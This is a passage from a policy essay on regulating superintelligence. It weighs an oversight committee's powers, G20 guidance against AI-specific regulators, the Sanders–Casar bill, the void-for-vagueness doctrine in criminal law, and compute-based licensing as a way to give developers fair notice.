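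The opposite worry is that the committee would have too much power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the powers their treaty needs to centralise AI chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a reader who doubts that anyone is about to build it would see a new surveillance power with no comparable danger to justify it. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries, should appeal to both readers.

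Governments have also been reluctant to create such bodies. In early September 2026, according to Forkast, all the G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulators specifically for AI and favour applying each sector's existing rules. That works for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can assess, but no existing sector covers a company using Heron in-house to design its successor. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced the day after the G20 meeting ended would instead create a department, with a board of experts to give it independent scientific advice, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

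Even a good committee would need a written mandate specifying which projects it must review, what harm it should prevent, and how sure it must be before it refuses a project. Its published decisions could then guide later developers, but the first few companies would have no precedents.

### What fair notice requires

A law using any of these approaches could carry prison sentences, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. US courts could then strike it down as too vague. The Supreme Court considers the risk of arbitrary enforcement more important than whether people had fair notice of what the law forbids, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025). The Court has struck down laws against loitering "with no apparent purpose" and against failing to show the police "credible and reliable" identification because they gave officers too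 much discretion.

Two cases are especially relevant to AI. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for conduct that "presents a serious potential risk" of injury to others. The Court found the clause hopelessly indeterminate, even though some crimes plainly fitted it. In the other case, a court held that a ban on drugs "substantially similar" to already illegal ones was too vague to apply to the defendants, because scientists did not agree on whether their substance was similar enough.

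A developer accused of owning a system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence could cite both cases. Experts don't agree on which abilities a catastrophe requires, so a borderline system resembles the disputed drug. *Johnson* fits less well because the clause in that case made judges imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate its risk. The Court said it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A prosecutor would likewise be applying the standard to a real model, though the risk would come from successors that nobody had built.

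The developer would still have a difficult case. Courts presume that an act of Congress is valid, and the Congressional Research Service notes that uncertainty about marginal cases doesn't automatically invalidate a law. *Vagueness Avoidance* (2024), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, explains that judges usually avoid the problem by reading vague words narrowly. The Supreme Court has also said it is "not unfair" to make people who deliberately go close to a line bear the risk of crossing it. This supports the view that AI companies should keep well away from a line whose position is uncertain. However, if a judge saved the law by reading it narrowly, it might no longer cover the systems lawmakers most wanted to stop.

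Congress can make a law less vulnerable to this challenge by listing what it covers, or by requiring proof of what the defendant knew or intended. Laws that require intent, such as those TsviBT suggested, would still miss a company that built a dangerous system by accident. Congress could also use civil penalties, since courts demand less precision from civil laws than from criminal ones.

Licensing would avoid much of the problem. Most drivers couldn't define safe driving precisely, but they know whether they have a licence. Congress could make it a crime to train a model above a set amount of compute without permission, and leave the judgement about safety to the officials who grant it. Developers would have fair notice even if those officials disagreed about what makes a model dangerous. The officials would still have to give consistent reasons for refusing permission, because developers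 could challenge a refusal in court. The compute threshold would also have to be low enough to cover every dangerous model.
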